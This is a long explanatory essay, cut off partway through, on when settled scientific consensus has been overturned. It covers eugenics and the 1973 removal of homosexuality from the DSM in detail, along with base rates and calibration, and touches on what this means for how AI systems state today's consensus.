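# When settled consensus was overturned, and what that implies for how AI systems treat today's consensus

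## What counts as a settled consensus, and what counts as its reversal?

A scientific consensus is broad agreement among the people competent to judge a question. Experts have sometimes abandoned such agreement. In the early twentieth century, many biologists and physicians supported eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Most geologists once denied that continents move, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and from the late 1970s health authorities told the public to eat less fat. People who distrust a present-day consensus often cite these episodes. The episodes also matter for AI systems, because chatbots learn from text that mostly records what people have agreed on so far, and they have to state it with some degree of confidence.

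How much the old cases prove depends on who had agreed on what, and on whether the later change showed them to be wrong.

### How much agreement makes a consensus

Consensus has no fixed percentage threshold. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén, in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, points out that a 51 to 49 split is a bare majority, while requiring 100% agreement would exclude nearly every case that people call a consensus. He reserves "unanimity" for complete agreement, "dissent" for disagreement with an existing consensus, and "dissensus" for a community so divided that it has no consensus to dissent from.

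Some philosophers, such as Aviezer Tucker, set a stricter test, under which no expert may dissent. Boaz Miller replies in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that any large community will contain a few holdouts. For example, a handful of scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but there is still a consensus that it does. Miller holds that a consensus exists when institutions have built the view into their work and only marginal dissent remains.

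A view is settled, as the term is used here, when the relevant community treats it as no longer needing argument. Textbooks state it without defending it, and researchers build on it. "Settled" describes how researchers work, which can suggest more confidence in the view than they privately have. Dellsén distinguishes belief from acceptance, a policy of treating something as true for some purpose, and notes that a scientist may use a theory for predictions while thinking it is probably false.

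Surveys give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect when a consensus is strong. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) invited 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to say whether they agreed that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2% agreed. That is low for such a plain claim, and the wording seems to be part of the reason. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed. When the team followed up with a Spanish statement that left out "beyond reasonable doubt", 142 of 143 respondents agreed and one was neutral. Vickers and colleagues suggest treating about 93% as the baseline for a solid consensus under their method. So if two differently worded surveys find 97% and 93% agreement, the experts may be equally sure of both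 claims.

### Experts, official bodies and the public

People use "the consensus" to mean expert judgement, official advice, or public opinion. These often differ, and many supposed reversals of science are changes in official advice or newspaper coverage.

Official bodies have to answer questions that researchers might prefer to leave open. Miller reports a distinction between academic consensus, on questions internal to science, and "interface" consensus, on questions where science meets policy. The two can behave very differently, as in the history of breast cancer screening that Charles C. Mann recounts in Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* (2025). In 1997 a conference convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the data did not support routine mammograms for women in their forties. After a 98–0 vote in Congress,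 the National Cancer Institute recommended them anyway. An independent government task force recommended against routine screening at that age in 2009 and for it in 2024. By Mann's account, the trial data changed little throughout. Someone who followed only the headlines would have counted several scientific reversals, although researchers had been having one long and fairly ordinary argument.

The World Health Organization's position on COVID-19 is a harder case. In March 2020 it stated as fact that the disease was not airborne, and it accepted the word "airborne", for some settings, only in December 2021. Aerosol scientists had objected within days of the first statement, so their view was not reversed. But the organisation's position did have expert support, because specialists in infectious disease had long assumed that nearly all respiratory pathogens travel in large droplets that soon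 fall to the ground. Whether there was a mistaken consensus depends on which group one regards as competent to judge. The definition of consensus does not settle that question, which also arises in several of the historical cases.

Public opinion is even further removed from settled consensus. The glossary of the climate website Skeptical Science notes that in everyday speech "consensus" usually means a popular opinion, which need not rest on evidence. Vickers and colleagues cite research showing that many people do not know a scientific consensus exists, or think experts are divided when they are not. Outsiders can also think experts are unanimous when they are not. *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) describes how its author, a blogger, believed for years that scientists were ignoring the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail when other teams repeat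 the experiment. He then came across a poll in the journal *Nature* in which 90% of scientists called the problem a crisis and 3% said there was none.

### Five kinds of change

From here on, "reversal" means that the community abandoned a settled view because it came to judge the view wrong, not merely because something better or more exact arrived. In ordinary speech, people call five kinds of change reversals, and these support quite different conclusions about present-day experts.

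The plainest kind of reversal is the refutation of a factual claim. In the early 1920s the zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, although he noted that his best cells showed only 46. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, at least 40 studies confirmed the figure of 48 over the next 33 years, until Tjio and Levan showed in 1956 that the right number was 46. Forty independent confirmations would have been overwhelming evidence, but these observers already expected 48, and people counting blurred, overlapping objects tend to find the number they expect.

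Other claims survive in a refined form. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, because its errors become noticeable only at very high speeds, in strong gravity or in very precise measurement. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn nevertheless treated the change from Newton to Einstein as a revolution, in which one framework displaced another. Both descriptions can be right, because Newton's equations remain an excellent approximation even though the assumption that time passes at the same rate for every observer is false. Calling something a reversal therefore requires saying exactly which statement turned out to be false.

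Practices can fail even when most of the reasoning behind them was sound. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs such as flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats that were known to predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in 1989 a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, found that patients on the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Doctors call this a medical reversal, meaning a finding, usually from a better trial, that a treatment already in use does not work or does harm.

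Sometimes experts redraw a category without anyone discovering an error. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Astronomers needed a rule because they had found other bodies like Pluto, not because they had discovered a mistake about its orbit or size.

Last, a society may reverse a moral judgement. Educated people in many societies defended slavery or took it for granted for centuries, but it came to be condemned almost everywhere. Facts played a part in the argument, but no measurement could have settled it the way counting chromosomes settled whether humans have 46 or 48.

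A single episode can contain several of these changes at once, which is one reason people disagree about what it proves.

Claims can also move in the opposite direction, from contested to settled. When Alphonse Laveran identified a parasite in the blood of malaria patients, Mann writes, his fiercest critics were followers of Louis Pasteur, who had just won the argument that microbes cause infection and who believed those microbes were bacteria, rather than defenders of the old theory that bad air caused the disease. Laveran was right, and his claim is now widely accepted. Such a change need not require anyone to reverse their position. In particle physics, an approach called S-matrix theory dominated the 1950s and 1960s and then lost its place to quantum field theory, but field theorists had been working all along, and the sizes of the two camps changed.

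### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

Asking how likely a present consensus is to fail means asking for a base rate, which is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, in which something happens. The rate can depend heavily on which class is used. Suppose, as an invented example, that the textbooks of 1950 stated 1,000 claims as settled and that experts have since rejected 50 of them as wrong, a base rate of 5%. Suppose also that 200 of the claims were less than ten years old when the textbooks appeared, and that 30 of the 50 failures were among them. The base rate is then 15% for the young claims and 2.5% for the other 800. A young claim belongs to both the class of 1,000 and the class of 200, so 5% and 15% are both correct base rates for it.

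Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Someone who had given each of the 1,000 claims a 95% chance of surviving would be perfectly calibrated. Someone who had said 99% would have expected 10 to fail, but 50 did. A third person who had said 85% for the young claims and 97.5% for the old ones would be as well calibrated as the first, and their estimates would be much more useful.

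Calibration therefore differs from accuracy. LessWrong, a community site devoted to reasoning, gives the example of a person who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, who is well calibrated but not very informative. A person who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time is more accurate but overconfident. Overconfidence is common on hard questions. In experiments from 1977, described in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were 65 to 70% confident when they were right about half the time.

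The textbook example is easy because the 1,000 claims are already counted. Past scientific theories are not, and Magnus and Callender (2004) doubt that there is any neutral way to count them. Their paper, *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, is about the philosophical debate over whether a theory's success is a sign that it is true. It is unclear, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Counting every hypothesis that anybody took seriously would include many failures, while counting only the theories that mature sciences accepted would bias the sample, because scientists chose those theories largely for their success.

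*The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies to them that defenders of science meant to vouch only for "well-established" theories, not for current theories in general. The reply is reasonable, and anyone defending a current consensus will want to use it. But it works only if one can tell which theories are well established before learning which of them failed. Otherwise, any theory that fails can be reclassified as never having been well established, and the base rate of failure becomes zero by definition.

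### Why famous reversals are a poor sample

People remember reversals of consensus that involved a ridiculed hero or terrible harm, but they rarely tell stories about a consensus that held, such as chemists' agreement since the nineteenth century that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Miller similarly points out that for every Galileo there are hundreds of misguided contrarians who are now forgotten.

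A medical example from Magnus and Callender shows why the forgotten dissenters matter. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test catches every real case but also gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people are tested, about 51 will test positive but only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill. The same arithmetic applies to dissenters. Even if the experts of the day had scorned every scientist who was later vindicated, it would not follow that a scorned scientist is likely to be right. That depends on how many other scientists the experts scorned, and nobody keeps a record of them.

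Well-known stories of overturned consensus are also often less accurate than they sound. *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* checked the first ten entries on a widely shared list of ridiculed scientists who proved right, and judged that only about a third fitted the description. J Harlen Bretz did endure decades of scorn for arguing that a huge flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Svante Arrhenius was supposedly scorned for his theory of charged particles in solution. His examiners were unimpressed by his thesis, but one of Europe's leading chemists read it and travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. This was one blogger's check of ten names, based partly on short online biographies, so it can't show how often such stories are wrong. It is still a good reason to go back to the record before drawing a lesson from a famous case.

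Lists of reversals leave out both the consensuses that held and the false ones that no one has yet exposed. For more than thirty years, the mistaken belief that humans have 48 chromosomes would have counted as a consensus that held. The well-known cases may therefore make experts seem wrong more often or less often than they are, but they can show how a mistaken consensus forms and what it takes to overturn it.

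The five cases below are famous, which makes them a biased sample. The last column is the most debatable, especially for dietary fat. The 2015 blog essay *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* describes large parts of mainstream nutrition science as having dropped the recommendation against fat, but people disagree about how widely specialists ever accepted it.

| Case | What people believed | Who believed it | When it changed | Kind of change |
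|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenics | Controlling who has children, by sterilisation if need be, would improve the population | Many geneticists, physicians and legislators in the United States and Europe | From the 1930s; some sterilisation laws lasted into the 1970s | Factual claims refuted, practice dropped, moral judgement reversed |
| Homosexuality | Homosexuality is a mental disorder | Most American psychiatrists | 1973 | Classification redrawn, along with a moral judgement |
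| Continental drift | Continents do not move sideways | Most geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia; fewer in South Africa | 1960s | Factual claim refuted |
| Stomach ulcers | Excess acid and stress cause most ulcers | Most specialists in digestive disease | Early 1980s to mid-1990s | Factual claim refuted, practice changed |
| Dietary fat | Eating less fat of all kinds protects the heart | Health authorities in the United States and Britain, with part of the nutrition profession | Gradually, from about 2000 | Official advice revised; claim refined or refuted, depending on the version |

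## How did eugenics become mainstream science, and what ended it?

Francis Galton, an English polymath and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, but he had no good theory of how parents pass on traits. Biologists found one in 1900, when they rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Mendel had explained his results by proposing that hereditary factors, later called genes, come in pairs and that each parent passes on one from each pair. Many traits in plants followed simple Mendelian ratios, and researchers soon looked for the same ratios in people.

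Leading geneticists linked their field to eugenics. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett ended *Mendelism* (1905), sometimes called the first genetics textbook, by claiming that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that it helps the individual but does nothing for the offspring. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) traces how close genetics and eugenics were in Britain. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed delegates to the First International Eugenics Congress in 1912, and in 1919 he became the first president of the Genetical Society, the professional body for British geneticists.

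In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910, and its staff collected family histories from across the country. In his contribution to *Heredity and Eugenics*, a published course of lectures (Castle, Coulter and colleagues, 1912), he wrote that if society kept "defectives" apart during their reproductive years, a single generation would reduce their number to practically nothing. Eugenics was also part of ordinary biology teaching. Harvard University Press had printed Castle's student textbook, *Genetics and Eugenics* (1916), five times by 1921.

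Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907 and other states followed, but courts struck down several of these laws. Virginia then arranged a test case. It had committed a young woman named Carrie Buck to an institution as "feebleminded" after she became pregnant, by her account through rape. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the state could sterilise her. Testimony from geneticists had helped Virginia win. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared the operation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", meaning Buck, her mother and her baby daughter, who later made her school's honour roll.

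Historians usually estimate that American doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. German doctors sterilised about 400,000 between 1934 and 1945. Swedish doctors sterilised about 63,000 between 1935 and 1975, although some patients had asked for the operation and historians disagree about how many freely consented. Britain never passed a sterilisation law. In 1931 Parliament voted 167 to 89 against a bill to allow voluntary sterilisation of "mental defectives".

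### Factual claims and a value judgement

Eugenics in most Western countries rested on the idea that genes control most human traits. Allen's *Eugenics and Modern Biology* includes alcoholism and pauperism among the traits eugenicists had in mind. The most important was "feeblemindedness", a label that institutions gave to people with learning disabilities and also to many who were merely poor, unschooled or sexually unconventional. From 1910 onwards, the American psychologist Henry Goddard published pedigrees that seemed to show it was caused by a recessive gene, which produces a trait only in people who have two copies.

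Eugenicists also argued that the population's inborn ability would decline because poorer people were having more children than the professional classes. The difference in family size was real, but the predicted decline followed only if the classes differed genetically. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out in 1924 that nobody could know whether they did without investigating it.

Even if both claims had been true, they would not have settled whose reproduction the state should prevent. Eugenicists often treated that question only briefly. *Eugenic Legislation*, an article from the period, calls the inheritance of mental deficiency "undisputed" under certain conditions, and in the next sentence treats it as evident that mental defectives are undesirable. In *Feeble-mindedness*, a review of Goddard's 1914 book, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* accepted that traits once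 attributed to single factors probably had several. He considered this secondary and still held that society had to protect itself.

Criticism of the evidence began early, and much of it came from other eugenicists. In 1913 David Heron, of the Galton Laboratory in London, argued that the reasoning of Davenport's office was so poor that it would harm the true progress of eugenics, according to the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*. One of his objections was that the Americans had tabulated some families only if at least one child was "defective", which inflates the apparent rate of inheritance. When two carriers of a recessive gene have two children, each child has a one in four chance of being affected. But if a researcher leaves out the families with no affected children, 57% of the remaining children will be affected on average.

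A year later Karl Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm used mental tests to argue that there was no sharp break between the "defective" and the normal, which counted against a single-gene explanation. Historians have since found confirmation bias, embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's work. But Harvard's Edward East had relied on that work in 1917, and Punnett relied on East.

### How fast could sterilisation work?

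Suppose a trait is recessive and people choose partners at random with respect to it. If the version of the gene that causes the trait makes up a fraction q of all copies of that gene in the population, then q² of people have the trait and 2q(1 − q) are carriers, who have one copy of that version and no symptoms. G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently published this result, now called the Hardy–Weinberg principle, in 1908. For a trait that affects 1 person in 10,000, q is 1 in 100, so there are about 198 carriers for each affected person, and affected people hold only 1% of the copies of the version that causes the trait.

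Now suppose that no affected person has children. Among everyone else the gene's frequency is q(1 − q)/(1 − q²), which simplifies to q/(1 + q), and this is its frequency in the next generation. Put another way, 1/q rises by exactly 1 each generation. Starting from q₀, the frequency after n generations is therefore

q₀/(1 + n·q₀).

If every affected person is prevented from having children, a gene with a starting frequency (q₀) of 1 in 100 takes 100 generations, or between two and three thousand years, to become half as common. Over that time, the incidence of the trait, which is the square of the gene's frequency, falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000.

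Punnett made this kind of calculation in 1917, in consultation with G. H. Hardy. He took East's estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feebleminded and found that reducing that to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years. Opponents of sterilisation soon put his numbers in their pamphlets.

Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a committed eugenicist, replied to Punnett in 1924. He kept Punnett's assumptions, and the same formula yields both men's figures, but Fisher reported the percentage fall in incidence after each generation instead of the number of generations needed for each tenfold fall (Aylward and McGuire, 2025, *Defective data*). Incidence would drop by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three.

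| Starting incidence | Fall in incidence after one generation | Generations needed to cut incidence tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17.4% | 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.0% | 68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 216 |

Punnett stressed the right-hand column, while Fisher stressed the top of the middle one. Fisher's figure also depends on a starting frequency of 1 in 100. If the starting frequency is East's 3 in 1,000, the fall in the first generation is about 10%.

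Fisher then disputed the assumption of random mating. If feebleminded people mostly had children with one another, affected people would hold a larger share of the gene's copies and sterilisation would work faster. The algebra was correct, but he took his evidence for such mating from Goddard.

The arithmetic therefore refuted Davenport's promise of success in one generation but not eugenics itself, since it left open whether a slow reduction was worth having. The American geneticist H. S. Jennings, who did much to explain the calculation to the public, still wrote in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain". Punnett himself concluded that eugenicists should look for a way to identify the carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

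People who worked in asylums had a better objection. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold reported that only about 5% of certified "defectives" had parents who were certified, so sterilising certified people could cut the numbers by 5% at most. Under Fisher's assumptions, about 19% should have had an affected parent. The gap suggests that his model was wrong or that certified people were already having few children. In July 1930 the president of the Eugenics Society, Britain's main campaigning body, described Fisher's number as one of its chief weapons. The society dropped the number from the second edition of its pamphlet, which it began preparing at the end of that year. After losing in Parliament in 1931, the society still supported sterilisation, but it replaced its main factual argument with the claim that poor people deserved the same access to the operation as rich people.

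### Who objected, and on what grounds

Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose work on fruit flies had shown that genes sit on chromosomes, objected to the genetics behind eugenics. In 1928 New Zealand's *Evening Post* cited him in *Mental Deficiency* as calling it extravagant to claim a single Mendelian factor for feeblemindedness. Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, had read a paper at the 1921 eugenics congress, but in 1927 he attacked eugenics in the *American Mercury*. He argued that eugenicists were passing off class and race prejudice as science and that distinguished people often had undistinguished parents.

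In Britain, Lancelot Hogben argued in *Genetic Principles in Medicine and Social Science* (1931) that heredity and environment interact, so a person's condition alone does not reveal their genes. His friend Lionel Penrose, a physician, then studied 1,280 cases of "mental defect" around Colchester and reported in 1938 that they had many different causes, some genetic and some environmental. Haldane said that science justified American eugenics about as well as the gospels justified the Inquisition.

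Several of these critics still wanted to improve humanity genetically. Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, told the eugenics congress of 1932 that nobody could identify good genes in a society with such unequal conditions. He thought selection should come after social reform. The document now called the Geneticists' Manifesto (1939) was written mainly by Muller and also signed by Haldane, Hogben and the biologist Julian Huxley. It rejected comparisons of the inborn worth of classes or races living under unequal conditions, but it looked forward to a time when people would consciously choose to have genetically better children.

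The Catholic Church objected to the aim as well as the means. In his December 1930 encyclical *Casti connubii*, Pope Pius XI held that the state has no direct power over the bodies of people who have committed no crime. His argument did not depend on how people inherit feeblemindedness, so no later discovery in genetics could have weakened it.

### Was there ever a scientific consensus?

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes says that there was not. People who reject climate science like to cite eugenics as a case in which scientists agreed and were wrong. Oreskes replied, in an interview that Portside republished, that "there never was any consensus among scientists on eugenics", and she pointed to British dissenters such as Haldane and Huxley. (The interview names Thomas Huxley, who died in 1895, so she presumably meant his grandson Julian.)

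Haldane and Julian Huxley are weak evidence that scientists rejected eugenics. Both men attacked the class prejudice of the movement's leaders, and Haldane attacked its American practice. But Haldane also helped found Oxford's student eugenics society in 1913 and, as the historian Diane Paul has argued, took the value of a socially responsible eugenics for granted throughout his life. In February 1927 Huxley and four others signed a letter urging members of the Genetical Society to support the Eugenics Society.

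Oreskes's claim that early geneticists were far from unanimous about eugenics is better supported, and Aylward and colleagues reach the same conclusion. William Bateson, who gave genetics its name, sympathised with eugenics but refused to join the Eugenics Society because he wanted to keep the new science independent. The 1927 letter produced only four recruits at the society's next council meeting.

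In the 1910s and 1920s, hardly any geneticists questioned that mental deficiency was mainly hereditary, and almost all assumed that a recessive gene caused it. The heredity of feeblemindedness therefore probably counts as a consensus among geneticists of that period under Miller's test, which allows for marginal dissent. Compulsory sterilisation does not meet the test, since British medical journals were often hostile to it and most American eugenicists before the 1930s preferred to confine people in institutions. Someone who read only the textbooks of the time would find the heredity of feeblemindedness stated as background fact and most of the argument directed at the remedy. A language model trained on text from before 1931 would be trained on the same pattern.

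Oreskes's denial is therefore too broad, but the people she was answering also overstate their case. By the time Germany began mass sterilisation in 1934, experts were openly divided over the genetics, but the public was unlikely to learn this from the Genetical Society. That year its members voted ten to five against letting its committee correct false statements about heredity in the press, a proposal prompted by Nazi claims about Jewish "blood". Haldane, the society's president, had feared that a protest would split it. Another member, the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman, had complained in 1930 that the profession's aloofness was doing harm.

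### What ended it?

Geneticists used to attribute the decline of eugenics to scientific progress. In their account, eugenics flourished while genetics was young and faded once researchers understood that most traits involve many genes and that selection against rare recessives is slow. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen has defended a careful version of this account, and Daniel Kevles, in his standard history of eugenics, gives scientific advances an important role alongside politics.

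Paul (2001), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses*, argues that advances in genetics did not end eugenics, and her best evidence is the chronology. Between 1904 and 1910, researchers proposed that several genes could act on one trait. The Hardy–Weinberg principle dates from 1908, and by 1917 East and Punnett had worked out what it meant for eugenics. Yet Germany, Japan and all the Scandinavian countries passed compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940. Paul attributes the new enthusiasm for sterilisation to the Depression, because a sterilised person could leave an institution and stop costing the state money. Better genetics could hardly have changed the minds of many supporters, who Paul says did not care whether feeblemindedness came from genes or upbringing, since they believed that such people made bad parents either way.

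Roll-Hansen answers that scientific findings can take decades to affect practice. Paul concedes this is possible, but warns that anyone free to choose the time limit afterwards can make the theory fit. Penrose's 1938 findings make the delay more plausible than the dates 1908 and 1917 suggest, because he tested the assumption behind the arithmetic, that mental deficiency is mainly genetic. He also removed eugenics from British academic life. As Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, he renamed the *Annals of Eugenics* the *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954, and by 1963 he had removed "eugenics" from his department's name.

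The Nazi example discredited eugenics with much of the public after 1945, but it affected some scientists and officials less than people often suppose. Fisher wrote in 1948 that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock. *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics*, from the same year, granted that each single-gene defect was rare and turned to differences of temperament. In the 1950s and 1960s Muller, Huxley, the chemist Linus Pauling and Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, argued that society should stop leaving reproduction to chance. American states and Canadian provinces kept sterilising people. Japan passed a new eugenic law in 1948 and kept it until 1996.

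Eugenics fell into lasting disrepute only by the mid-1970s. Paul gives most of the credit to the civil rights, patients' rights and women's movements, which treated reproduction as a private matter in which the state should not interfere. The timing supports her, and so does the changing use of the Hardy–Weinberg principle. In the 1920s most people saw the principle as a reason to hunt for hidden carriers, but by the 1970s the same mathematics seemed to prove that eugenics was futile.

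Paul cautions that she looked mainly at famous geneticists, whose opinions may have differed from those of doctors, social workers or the public. During the 1970s journalists also turned to bioethicists instead of geneticists on questions about reproduction, so some of the apparent change in opinion may reflect whom they consulted. Sweden ended its sterilisation programme in 1975, nearly forty years after Penrose published his survey.

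## Why did psychiatrists stop classing homosexuality as a disorder in 1973?

Sterilisation programmes ended largely because people came to see them as an abuse of power, and the campaign against psychiatry's view of homosexuality began with a similar complaint. The campaigners wanted to change the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which describes the conditions the American Psychiatric Association regards as mental disorders. Doctors use it to diagnose patients, and insurers and public officials rely on its labels. The first edition, from 1952, classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". In the second edition, DSM-II (1968), the association moved it to the "sexual deviations", a group that also included fetishism and paedophilia.

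Sigmund Freud wrote late in his life that homosexuality "cannot be classified as an illness", but most psychoanalysts of the next generation disagreed, according to Drescher's *Out of DSM* (2015). They followed Sandor Rado, who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that inadequate parenting made some people afraid of the other sex. Psychoanalysts had great influence in American psychiatry at the time, and Rado's view spread through the profession. By 1955 the Group for the Advancement of Psychiatry was describing persistent adult homosexuality as a symptom of "a severe emotional disorder". The label could even seem humane, since sodomy was a crime in every state and some early gay organisations preferred being called ill to being called immoral.

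### Evidence from patients and from everyone else

Psychiatrists drew their evidence about homosexuality from their patients. In the late 1950s, the New York psychoanalyst Irving Bieber had 77 psychiatrists fill in long questionnaires about their patients, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The study, published in 1962, covered just over 200 men, about half of them homosexual. Bieber concluded that homosexuality grew out of disturbed relations with parents and that psychoanalysis could sometimes reverse it. Charles Socarides, another New York analyst, reached similar conclusions from his own patients.

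Bieber compared homosexual patients with heterosexual men who were also patients. He could look for differences in how the two groups had grown up, but he could not tell whether homosexual men who never consulted a psychiatrist were ill. The psychiatrists who filled in the questionnaires also knew which patients were homosexual, and they had learned in their training what to expect.

The zoologist Alfred Kinsey and his colleagues interviewed thousands of Americans outside the clinic, and in 1948 they reported that 37% of men had had some homosexual experience. Their volunteers were not a random sample, and Drescher notes that researchers now put the share of homosexual people at 1 to 4%, below the 10% often quoted from Kinsey's work. How common a condition is has little bearing on whether it is an illness, since tooth decay is common too. Kinsey's figures mattered mainly because they implied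 that psychiatrists had met only a small and unusual part of the population they were describing.

In *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (1957), Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist in Los Angeles, tested the claim of illness more directly by comparing 30 homosexual men with 30 heterosexual men, matched in pairs for age, IQ and education. She found the homosexual men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and turned away anyone in therapy. Two experts on the Rorschach inkblot test, which clinicians then used to diagnose homosexuality, read each man's responses knowing only his age, and rated his adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted). One expert rated 22 of the homosexual men and 23 of the heterosexual men as average or better. The other gave that rating to 22 of the homosexual men and 19 of the heterosexual men.

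Hooker then showed the experts the records in matched pairs and asked which man in each pair was homosexual. One expert got 17 of the 30 pairs right and the other got 18. Someone tossing a coin would get 15 right on average, and 18 or more about 18% of the time. A third expert rated the men from stories they had made up about pictures, and he also found no significant difference between the groups. But most of the homosexual men told at least one openly homosexual story, so he could tell which group they were in.

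The study had clear limits, and Hooker discussed several of them. She had not drawn a random sample, which she thought nobody could do, and she had dropped five visibly disturbed men from each group, so her results could not show how common mental illness was among homosexual men in general. The inkblot ratings were also unreliable. Her two experts gave the same rating in only 19 of 60 cases, and a test that measures adjustment badly can miss a real difference. But Hooker wrote that all she needed was "a single case in which the answer is negative," because psychiatrists had claimed that homosexuality was always a symptom of illness, and one clear exception would disprove that.

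Hooker also saw that a psychiatrist could accept all her findings and still call homosexuality an illness, by holding that the illness affected only sexual behaviour and left the rest of the personality intact. No test of general adjustment could refute him, because he would be counting homosexuality itself as the symptom.

### From the protests to Spitzer's proposal

American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research until protesters disrupted their meetings. Bayer describes the campaign in *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (1987). At the association's convention in San Francisco in May 1970, activists heckled a speaker who was describing aversion therapy, which tries to suppress homosexual desire by pairing it with something unpleasant. One doctor called for the police to shoot the protesters. A sympathetic psychiatrist then warned the organisers that activists might break up the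 whole 1971 meeting unless they were given their own panel. The organisers quickly agreed, but the activists still stormed a ceremony at that meeting.

The 1972 convention was calmer. John Fryer, a psychiatrist billed as Dr. Anonymous, wore a mask and cloak and told the audience that he was homosexual and that more than 200 other homosexual psychiatrists were attending. He had good reason to fear for his career if anyone recognised him. If he was right about the number, psychiatrists had been working alongside many colleagues whom their manual called disordered, apparently without noticing anything wrong with them.

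Robert Spitzer, a member of the committee responsible for the manual's classifications, first met the protesters in October 1972 and arranged a hearing for them. On 8 February 1973 the psychologist Charles Silverstein presented Hooker's work, Kinsey's and several later studies to the committee. None of the members was an expert on homosexuality, and Bayer reports that much of the research was new to them, although Hooker had published her paper sixteen years earlier.

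Spitzer did not support the activists at first, but he changed his mind over the following months as he read the studies and met homosexual people who were content with their lives. At the Honolulu convention in May, an activist took him to a private gathering of gay psychiatrists unannounced, and some of them were horrified to see him. Within a month he had written a proposal.

Spitzer set out his argument in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973). He wrote that a condition is a psychiatric disorder only if it regularly causes distress or regularly goes with a general impairment in social functioning. Many homosexual people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify. Many psychiatrists still considered it less than optimal. Spitzer replied that if being less than optimal made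 something a disorder, the manual would also have to list celibacy, religious fanaticism, racism and vegetarianism. He proposed a new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were unhappy about being homosexual.

Spitzer explicitly denied that the change would make homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality. Psychiatrists who disagreed about homosexuality could therefore still support him. One of his strongest backers, Louis Jolyon West, still believed homosexuality usually reflected disturbed development.

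### The trustees and the referendum

The APA Foundation's profile *Robert Spitzer, M.D* credits Spitzer and his task force with recommending the change after carefully evaluating the evidence. In Bayer's account, however, the committee never formally approved the proposal, and its chairman, Henry Brill, described the committee as "completely divided". Brill thought the social case for the change was very good and the medical case much less clear. The council above the committee passed the proposal unanimously, largely because it customarily deferred to its expert committees.

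On 15 December 1973 the association's trustees voted nine to four, with two abstentions, to replace homosexuality with the new category. One trustee then suggested a softer wording, that homosexuality by itself "does not necessarily constitute a psychiatric disorder". With "necessarily" added, the trustees voted thirteen to none, again with two abstentions. The word does not appear in the text the association later printed in the manual.

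Opponents led by Bieber and Socarides collected more than 200 signatures and forced a referendum of the whole membership. During the campaign, psychiatrists received a letter from the association's leading figures urging them to uphold the decision. They were not told that an official of the National Gay Task Force had helped draft it, or that the group had paid for the mailing. An internal inquiry later called the omission unwise but did not find that the letter's signatories had acted unethically.

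The association announced the result in April 1974. *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* (Schmeck, 1974) reported 5,854 votes for the trustees' decision (58%), 3,810 against and 367 abstentions.

### Was this science by vote?

Critics have long described the decision as politics passed off as science, and they had a good deal of evidence. Activists had put the subject on the agenda by threatening disruption. The association acted within a year instead of waiting for the new edition of the manual it already planned for 1978. By Bayer's account, Spitzer worked out his definition of disorder only after deciding that homosexuality did not belong in the manual.

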